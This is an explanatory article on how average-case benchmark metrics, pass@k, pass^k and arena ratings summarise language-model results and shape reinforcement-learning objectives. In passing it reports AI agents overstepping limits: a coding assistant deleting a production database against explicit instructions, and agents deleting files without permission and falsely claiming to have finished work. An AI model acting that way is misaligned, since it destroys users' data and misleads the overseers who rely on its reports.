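# Average-case benchmark metrics and how they shape the training of language models

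## What is an average-case metric, and what does it leave out?

An average-case metric is a score that reports how well a system does on average across a set of tasks, runs or votes. Most of the scores people use to compare language models are of this kind. If a developer announces that a new model gets 90% on a test, that figure is the mean of several hundred or several thousand results. A tail metric instead reports the worst part of those results, such as accuracy on the group of questions the model handles worst, or performance when someone deliberately searches for failures. The choice of metric affects more than reporting, because developers compete on published scores and train their models with those scores in mind. Whether leaderboards built on tail metrics would lead them to train differently is an open question.

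The tests are called benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components: a learning problem, a standard dataset with a part held back for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. They trace the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had paid for much of early AI research and seen many grand promises fail. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted what was later called the Common Task Framework, in which teams built systems on public data and the agency compared those systems on data the teams had not seen. Funders deciding which team is ahead want one number per team, and the average error on unseen data gives them that.

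Running a model on a benchmark produces a separate result for each task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the result can change from one run to the next. It can also change with the wording of the request, which differs between users. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question i as s(i) = x(i) + ε(i), where x(i) is the mean score the model would get over infinitely many attempts at that question and ε(i) is the random deviation from that mean on one attempt. The leaderboard entry is the mean of the s(i), which estimates how the model would do on new tasks from the same population. A user whose tasks come from a different population should expect a different average.

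### Other ways to summarise the same results

Let Z stand for an outcome, with higher values better. On a right-or-wrong test Z is 1 or 0, but it could also be a model's success rate on one task over many runs, or a sum of money lost with a minus sign in front. The expectation weights each possible value by its probability:

E[Z] = Σ z · P(Z = z)

The α-quantile of a distribution is the smallest value z for which P(Z ≤ z) is at least α, so with α at 10%, roughly a tenth of outcomes fall at or below it. In finance, this number is called value at risk. The outcomes below a low quantile are the lower tail. The quantile shows where the tail begins, but not how bad the outcomes in it are.

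The worst case is the minimum, min Z. It is the strictest summary and the hardest to measure, because no sample of results can rule out a worse one. The lowest result found in a search for failures is only an upper bound on min Z.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest mean accuracy among several predefined groups of inputs (the minimum over groups g of E[Z | g]). Having to define the groups beforehand is a real limitation, because the group that matters may have no label. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a medical-imaging model with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer.

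Conditional value at risk (CVaR) needs no labels. It is the average outcome within the worst fraction α of cases. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a form that suits optimisation:

CVaR(Z; α) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − Z, 0)] }

Here η is an adjustable threshold. Outcomes above it add no penalty, and each outcome below it adds a penalty proportional to the shortfall, scaled up by 1/α. At the best choice of η, the expression equals the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α = 1, that fraction includes every outcome, so CVaR equals the expectation. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case.

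### Three models that score 90%

Consider a benchmark of 1,000 tasks and three imaginary models.

- Fixed solves 900 tasks every time and fails the same 100 every time.
- Scattered fails every task one time in ten, at random.
- Lopsided succeeds 95% of the time on 900 tasks and 45% of the time on a group of 100.

All three have an expected score of 90%; for Lopsided, the sum is 855 + 45 = 900. CVaR here is the average long-run success rate over the worst tasks.

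| Model | Mean accuracy | CVaR, worst 10% of tasks | CVaR, worst 20% of tasks | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90% | 0% | 50% | 0.95 points |
| Scattered | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.95 points |
| Lopsided | 90% | 45% | 70% | 0.95 points |

The last column shows that error bars do not reveal the difference. For right-or-wrong scoring the usual standard error is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), where s̄ is the mean score and n the number of tasks, so equal means give equal error bars. Miller splits the underlying variance into differences between questions and luck within each question. The total is 0.09 in every case, but all of it lies between questions in Fixed and all of it lies within them in Scattered. In Lopsided, a quarter lies between questions and three quarters within them.

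People using these models would have very different experiences. A firm whose work falls within Fixed's 900 tasks would never see a failure, while one whose work falls in the other 100 would find the model useless, even with retries. But both firms could learn this in an afternoon, then give the model the tasks it can do and leave the rest to staff.

Scattered has no such boundary, so every answer needs checking, and a job that chains ten such tasks succeeds only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). But if the user can recognise a failure, a second attempt cuts the failure rate to 1%.

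Most users of Lopsided would think it better than its score, since they see it fail only one time in twenty. But suppose the group of 100 tasks is made up of questions in Welsh. Welsh speakers then get a wrong answer more often than a right one. Raising accuracy on the Welsh questions to 95% would add five points to the headline score, but only half a point if the test had ten Welsh questions instead of 100. The average weights each group by its share of the test, which depends on who assembled the test. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), a study of 19 language-model benchmarks, found that pruning over-represented subject areas substantially shifted scores on some of them, including PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions.

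Real models show this pattern too, though less neatly. In *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics, the US standards agency NIST describes a set of models that averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, the models were more consistent on any given question and varied more from question to question, which is closer to Fixed. Their results on the logic task were closer to Scattered.

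Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, reworded benchmark questions without changing their meaning and asked each model every version. On a set of school mathematics problems, four models were within 2.8 points of each other in ordinary accuracy, but the share of problems they got right under every wording differed by up to 11.1 points. In about half of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the better model depended on whether success was required on at least one of five wordings or on all five. The same distinction exists among scores based on repeated runs.

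CVaR also fails to distinguish Fixed, Scattered and Lopsided if it is applied to single right-or-wrong results instead of long-run success rates. Each has 10% zeros, so the worst tenth averages zero for all three. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in training, where a single question yields only a 0 or a 1, by adding up the results of several questions into a bundle before looking at the tail. Anyone who reports a tail metric therefore has to state whether the tail is taken over single results, bundles, success rates or something else.

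### A wrong answer and a deleted database

Most benchmarks count every failure the same. An answer in the wrong format scores zero, and so does an attempt in which the model deletes the files it was supposed to edit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

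Two models that each fail 100 of 1,000 tasks both score 90%. The first might give 100 badly formatted answers that cost a dollar each to fix, while the second might give 99 such answers and destroy a database worth $50,000 in its other failure. The average cost per task would then be ten cents for the first model and about fifty dollars for the second.

The scoring loses information about severity when it turns every outcome into a 1 or a 0. Averaging doesn't cause this loss, since average cost is also an average and easily separates the two models. Recording severity would only partly help, because rare events take large samples to detect. If a model destroys a database once in 1,000 tasks on average, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no such event. If the rate is once in 10,000 tasks, that chance rises to 90%.

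### The average as a training objective

A training objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. In a language model's first stage of training, this is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

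In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the reward comes from a program that can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem whose solution is known. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write the objective as one expectation inside another. Training looks for the model parameters θ that maximise

E over problems (x, a) of [ E over answers y from the model of r(y, a) ]

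where x is the problem, a the reference answer, and r(y, a) is 1 if the model's answer y agrees with a and 0 if not. The inner expectation is the model's success rate on a single problem, which the paper calls ρ. The outer one averages ρ over all problems.

This objective is risk-neutral, meaning it depends only on the expected outcome, not on how outcomes are spread. Averaging over answers hides whether a model is erratic or steady, and averaging over problems hides whether its failures cluster. Fixed, Scattered and Lopsided all get 0.9. Lifting one problem's success rate from 45% to 55% raises the objective by the same amount as lifting another's from 85% to 95%. These differences would disappear if training reached 100%, but it stops short of that, and which failures it fixes along the way depends on what the objective rewards.

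Training from human feedback has the same structure, except that a learned estimate of human preference replaces the checking program. Liu and colleagues point out that when a model is constrained on its expected harmfulness, very safe responses can offset harmful ones.

Practical algorithms depart from the formula a little. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual baseline for RLVR, samples several answers to a problem and divides each answer's advantage over the group mean by the spread of rewards in the group. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, some technical terms aside, this amounts to maximising the average of 2·arcsin(√ρ) instead of the average of ρ. That average is about 2.83 for Fixed, 2.57 for Lopsided and 2.50 for Scattered, the three imaginary models. Among models with equal averages of ρ, GRPO therefore favours the one whose failures are most concentrated, which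 makes it less cautious than a risk-neutral objective. Ren and colleagues also stress that GRPO gets no learning signal from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong.

### Why averages became standard

The mean dominates for good reasons. It requires only one attempt per task and is easy to compare across systems. Rabanser and colleagues, who criticise it, grant that it also gives developers a clear target to optimise.

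The mean is also much more statistically stable than tail metrics. In the example, its standard error is just under one point, while Lopsided's accuracy on its weak group is measured on only 100 tasks and has a standard error of five points. CVaR is even harder to estimate. Suppose an evaluator runs Scattered ten times on each task and averages the tenth of tasks with the lowest scores. All tasks are equally hard for Scattered by construction, but some will score low by chance, and selecting those gives an estimate of about 72% instead of the true 90%. A leaderboard that used this estimate carelessly would rank models by chance differences in their scores.

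Comparisons based on averages have also held up well. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that in image recognition, accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another, but model rankings did to a surprising degree. The leading designs ranked in the same order even on a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from the standard one in everything but size. Rankings are less stable for language models. Their leaderboards often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models can change the order of the top ones.

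Finally, the average is often what a buyer wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents an old argument from decision theory that uses the law of large numbers. Over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average result is almost certain to be close to the expected one. A company that sorts a million invoices with Scattered can expect about 100,000 errors, give or take a few hundred. If each error costs the same small sum to correct, the company can set a budget using only the mean accuracy.

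Two of the standard objections in the encyclopedia also apply here. First, some decisions are not repeated often enough for the results to average out, such as those of a company with one production database. Second, the argument requires independent trials, and copies of one model share their weaknesses. If the company had bought Fixed, and its invoices happened to be of the kind that Fixed cannot read, it would have a million errors. Switching supplier may not help much, since Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the same questions.

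## What behaviour do pass@k and pass^k reward?

When a model attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Benchmarks report both as averages over tasks. When k = 1, both equal ordinary accuracy, which researchers often write as pass@1. With larger k, they favour very different models, and training for one produces different behaviour from training for the other.

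### Pass@k and the value of a lucky attempt

Pass@k comes from research on writing computer code. It became standard after *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short programs. The paper credits the metric to Kulal and colleagues (2019). The Codex paper's benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written programming problems, each with unit tests that run the code and compare its output with the right one. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

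The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k answers and see whether any is correct, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead generated n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. The benchmark score is the average of this quantity over all problems.

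Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem, two of them succeed, and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them use only the eight failures, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 instead gives 67%, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average. The chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, flattens as p rises, so overestimating p lowers it by less than an equal underestimate raises it.

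A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can recognise the correct answer among the k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe the metric as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best attempt. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with a single attempt and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick from 100 attempts. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, which is about a sixth of the improvement achieved with the tests.

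Experiments with Codex also showed that pass@k rewards variety. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More randomness can make a single attempt less likely to succeed, but it also makes 100 attempts more varied, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

### Pass^k and the customer who calls once

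Sierra, a customer-service AI company, introduced pass^k in June 2024 with its benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench). In each task, the model acts as a service agent for an airline or a shop. It talks to a customer simulated by another language model, and looks up or changes bookings and orders while following the company's policies. The company wants the same request handled correctly every time, and a customer who wants to change a flight has no use for the best of eight conversations. The estimator mirrors the one for pass@k. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k). If eight of ten attempts succeed, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%.

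The first results were poor. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the airline tasks on an early leaderboard in the *τ-bench* code repository, with 46% for pass^1 and 22.5% for pass^4.

Those models are long out of date, and many of the tasks turned out to be faulty. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page on the original airline set lists known problems in 24 of its 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra's third version of the benchmark, released in March 2026, includes corrections from users. The *tau2 bench* repository lists more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. A wrong answer key lowers both pass@k and pass^k because it fails correct attempts. An ambiguous task affects them differently. If a model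 reads it the intended way half the time, the task counts almost fully towards pass@8 (99.6%) and hardly at all towards pass^8 (0.4%).

Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports results on the 26 airline tasks without known faults. Its most consistent agent has an accuracy of 83.1% and scores 0.77 for how reproducible its outcomes are across runs. Two other agents both score 0.65 for reproducibility, but their accuracies are 80.8% and 59.2%.

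Newer models have similar scores. The *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, which uses the second version of the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.2% and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page marks that version as saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separate the best models well. But these scores are average accuracies, and an average of 80% is compatible with any pass^8 from 17% to 80%, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks.

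On *TAU manufacturing*, an adaptation of τ-bench by the data company Toloka, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 60% of the tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 6% in all five (pass^5). So it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on more than half of the tasks.

### Equal accuracy, opposite rankings

Two imaginary models, Fixed and Scattered, both average 90%, but Fixed always fails the same 10% of tasks, while Scattered fails at random. Fixed's pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%, because repeating a task never changes its result. Scattered's pass@8 is almost 100%, and its pass^8 is 43%. Scattered would therefore rank above Fixed on a pass@8 leaderboard and below it on a pass^8 leaderboard.

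For a single task with success rate p and independent attempts, pass^k is p^k. The same formula gives a whole benchmark's pass^k from its accuracy only if every task has the same success rate. It works for Scattered, whose pass^8 of 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power, but for Fixed it gives 43% when the true figure is 90%. Averaging p^k over tasks never gives a lower figure than raising the average p to the power k, and the gap widens as the tasks' success rates become more unequal. GPT-4o's accuracy on the retail tasks was 61%, which gives 2% when raised to the eighth power, but its measured pass^8 was about 25%, so its failures must have clustered in particular tasks.

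At a given average accuracy, uneven success rates across tasks raise pass^k but lower pass@k, because a task the model can't solve stays unsolved however many attempts it gets. Pass^k therefore tends to favour the model whose failures are concentrated in fewer tasks, even though it sounds like the stricter test.

### What happens when the score becomes the reward

Suppose a developer uses one of these scores as the reward in RLVR. How hard training works on a task depends on how much the score rises when the task's success rate p rises a little. For mean accuracy, this weight is 1 whatever the task. Differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1) for pass@k, and differentiating p^k gives k·p^(k−1) for pass^k. With k = 8 the weights are:

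| Success rate p | Mean accuracy | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.83 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 3.83 |

Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that the pass@k weight is k times the chance that k − 1 other attempts all fail. An extra success matters only if no other attempt succeeds. By the same reasoning, the pass^k weight is k times the chance that the other attempts all succeed, since an extra success makes no difference if any of them fails.

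The same is true of larger changes. Raising a task's success rate from 10% to 20% adds 26 points to its pass@8 and almost nothing to its pass^8, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds almost nothing to its pass@8 and 57 points to its pass^8.

Pass^k is therefore a bad objective for a developer who wants to fix a model's worst tasks. It puts almost no weight on the task with the lowest success rate, whereas an objective aimed at the worst task would put all its weight there. Training for pass^k would make the model dependable on tasks it had nearly mastered and leave it bad at the rest. That might suit a company that can avoid giving the model the tasks it is bad at.

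The update for a task depends on its weight and also on its mix of right and wrong answers, because training needs both to learn from. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the ordinary update is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference between the average directions in which the task's correct and incorrect answers push the model. If that difference is about the same size for every task, the ordinary update is strongest at a success rate of 50%. Multiplying by the weights moves the peak to 1/(k + 1) for pass@k and k/(k + 1) for pass^k, which are 11% and 89% when k = 8.

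Pass@k training also favours variety. For example, a model might have two methods for a type of problem. Method A solves 60% of the problems and method B solves the other 40%, but the model cannot tell which method a problem needs. If it always uses A, its accuracy, pass@8 and pass^8 are all 60%. If it picks a method at random each time, its accuracy drops to 50% and its pass^8 to 0.4%, but its pass@8 rises to 99.6%. Training for accuracy or pass^k would therefore push the model towards always using A, while training for pass@k would keep it using both methods.

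### Training with pass@k as the reward

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, tried this at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. They started from GRPO, whose group-relative advantages compare each answer with the whole group sampled for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

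Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Pass@k Training rewards sets of k answers. A set gets a reward of 1 if any answer in it is correct, and each answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the sets that contain it. The simplest version samples new answers for every set, which takes a lot of compute. A second version uses less compute by reusing answers in randomly drawn sets, and the final version replaces the random draws with a formula that covers every possible set.

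When k = 4, the same eight answers form 70 possible sets, of which 55 contain a correct answer. The advantages become +0.52 for correct answers and −0.17 for incorrect ones. If six of the eight answers are correct, every set of four contains at least one of them, so all sets earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Under ordinary GRPO, the model would learn as much from this problem as from the one with two correct answers. In Chen, Qin and colleagues' analysis, the total learning signal peaked at problems the model solved 25% of the time, compared with 50% under ordinary training.

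They tested the method on two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, using a collection of puzzles called Enigmata. They also tested it on Seed1.5-VL-Small, an internal ByteDance model, using two tests of reasoning about images. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@k, as percentages.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Pass@k training | Pass@k, then ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
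| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

According to the paper's summary, pass@k training improves pass@k without harming pass@1. This understates the result for the small Qwen model, whose scores on both metrics rose well above those from ordinary training. It slightly overstates the result for the other two models, which gained 1.4 and 1.1 points of pass@k over ordinary training but lost 0.7 points of pass@1.

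Variety seems to help most where ordinary training gets stuck, which may be why the small model gained so much. On the cryptography puzzles, it solved 1.2% after ordinary training alone and 96.9% after pass@k training followed by ordinary training. The larger Qwen model did not get stuck, reaching 95.8% with ordinary training alone.

Other researchers had derived pass@k training by differentiating the metric directly instead of adjusting the advantages. Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed how the two approaches are related. With many sampled answers, the formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues amounts to maximising (2/k)·arcsin(√pass@k) on each problem, a pass@k version of the arcsine objective behind GRPO. They also showed how to start from an objective and derive the update. A developer chooses any smooth function F of the success rate p and multiplies the ordinary update by its slope, F′(p).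 With F(p) = p^k, the same code would train for pass^k.

### Does training for accuracy lower pass@k?

In the two-method example, training for accuracy pushes the model towards method A, so it stops solving the problems that only method B can solve. In real models, this would appear as a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@k at large k. Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), starting a dispute that was still going in late 2026.

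*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a success rate of zero.

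Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind those given to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had found at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k.

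*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the curves really cross. Pass@k values at neighbouring k are calculated from the same answers, so an error bar at each point gives little information about the whole curve. Yang counted a crossing only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for multiple tests.

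Whether the curves crossed also depended on the limit on answer length. On one set of 1,000 problems, the curves for a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters and the untrained model did not cross when answers could run to about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text). They crossed at 16,000, but the crossing was significant only at 32,000. The untrained model wrote longer answers, and the lowest limit cut off 31% of them, compared with 12% of the trained model's.

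An effect can exist even if it fails a strict test, so Yang ran a cleaner experiment with the longest limit and 1,060 competition problems, screened for overlap with one model's training data. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their originals somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, while two with 7 billion showed no significant loss.

The loss in the smaller models came from a few problems. Before training, the original model solved two particular competition problems equally often, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Across the models, 2–3% of the problems that the original could solve collapsed like this, usually because the trained model kept repeating a single wrong answer, but most hard problems became easier. Pass@k at large k is very sensitive to these collapses. A model that solves a problem 1%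 of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but at 0.01% the chance is only 2.5%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, that training samples only a few attempts at each problem, so the model can commit to the wrong answer.

A fall in pass@k could also hide new abilities. Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that training usually samples only about eight answers per problem. If even one of the eight is correct, pass@256 for that problem is probably close to 100% already. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but adds almost nothing to pass@256 and makes the model's answers less varied.

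They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times before training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems where none of the eight answers was correct, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that the overall decline doesn't prove RLVR teaches nothing new.

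*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds evidence for the narrower view. It found that training changed which answers a model produced but did not reshape the internal signals associated with errors in arithmetic reasoning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that RLVR mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may unlock new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

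Liu (2026) argues in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that the trade-off follows from the mathematics. In Liu's model, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, and training multiplies the probability of strategy j by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate and τ measures how long training has run. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, so the more successful strategies gain probability from the rest. If methods A and B start with equal probabilities, training to τ = 10 raises the chance of choosing A to 88%. Accuracy rises from 50% to 58%, and pass@8 falls from 99.6% to about 86%.

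Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, every gain in pass@1 makes the model worse at some problem. A rule against getting worse at any problem would therefore also prevent the gain. The original model overtakes the trained one at large k only if the problems the trained model gets worse at include the hardest ones. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favour it without making the model worse at any of them.

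The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes a fixed set of strategies. Liu concludes that reinforcement cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but the theorem does not cover a model that learns a new strategy during training. Yang's controlled experiment fits this reading. Four GRPO runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model fell behind the original at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version that learned from supplied solutions was ahead of the original at every number of attempts.

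## What behaviour does an arena rating reward?

Pass@k and pass^k both require a program that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. No program can do this reliably for a cover letter or advice about a family quarrel, so developers also compare models by asking people which answers they prefer. The best-known comparison of this kind is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It ranks models by an arena rating, a score fitted to many human votes between pairs of anonymous answers.

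Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes how a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of the answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the rankings.

### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would be unfair to a model that met strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that

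P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91%, or odds of ten to one. The number 400 comes from the Elo system used in chess and only sets the size of a point. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

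Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) notes that this is a logistic regression. If a model wins 60% of its votes against an opponent rated 1300, the odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a lead of 70 points, so its rating is 1370. The same win rate against an opponent rated 1200 would give it a rating of 1270.

The arena originally used Elo's method, which adjusts the ratings after every game. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that ratings updated this way adapt when conditions change but never settle. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

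For a given list of matchups, the basic fit depends only on how many battles each model won, not on which battles it lost or how badly. An arena rating is therefore an average-case metric.

### One disastrous answer in 1,000

Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a fixed opponent. A new version then gives a disastrous answer to one request in 1,000, and that answer always loses. Its win rate falls to 0.999 × 60%, or 59.94%, and its rating falls by about 0.4 points.

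| Change to the model | Win rate | Lead over the opponent | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70.4 | – |
| One answer in 1,000 becomes disastrous | 59.94% | 70.0 | −0.4 |
| One answer in 100 becomes disastrous | 59.4% | 66.1 | −4.3 |
| Voters like its answers slightly more overall | 61% | 77.7 | +7.3 |

The fall is so small partly because a vote, like a right-or-wrong score, does not record severity, so a loss counts the same whether the answer was deadly or dull. Another reason is that the model would have lost 40% of those battles anyway. A developer could offset the disastrous answers by winning six more votes in every 10,000, perhaps by making the model open its answers in a friendlier way.

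The fall would also be too small to notice on the leaderboard. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and with that many votes the standard error of this rating is about 11 points. It would take roughly 670,000 votes to shrink the standard error to the size of the fall.

### What voters notice

The calculation assumes that voters recognise a disastrous answer, but often they can't. If the answer gives a wrong drug dose in a clear and confident paragraph, most voters have no reason to doubt it. The model may still win its usual 60% of votes, and then its rating doesn't fall. Other harms come only after the vote, when somebody runs the code or follows the advice.

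Voters respond to presentation. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the arena, introduced style control, which adds four features of the answers to the regression: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates how these features affect votes, and the models' ratings exclude that effect. A model that wins because its answers are longer loses that advantage. The four features do not include flattery or false confidence.

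Arena has since found other influences on votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added both effects to the regression, as it had with style.

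Factual errors need a different remedy because someone has to find them first. Arena acknowledges that votes may not reflect whether an answer is true, since checking claims by hand is slow. In July 2026 it introduced an optional ranking in which automated search agents check the claims. The answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins a separate comparison on factual accuracy, which counts for 25% of the combined rating.

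The agents checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and judged 87% of them true. At five claims per answer, that leaves about two false claims for every three answers. Factuality and popularity had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality rose, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. Nearly every developer's models had become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual. This suggests that a developer can climb the leaderboard for years without making its models more truthful, though it doesn't prove that chasing votes made other models less accurate.

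The factual contest is also based on an average, so a dangerous falsehood counts the same as a harmless one. In October 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard that is closer to a count of harmful events. Its Alignment Index is based on checks for unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished the work, across 90,000 sessions in which 27 models carried out tasks for users. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission.

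### Choosing the variant that voters like

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but it had entered a different version in the arena. Meta's launch announcement advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". LMArena later described this version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (both quoted in Willison, 2025). The arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

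LMArena published more than 2,000 battles from the experimental version of Meta's Maverick model. It also tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

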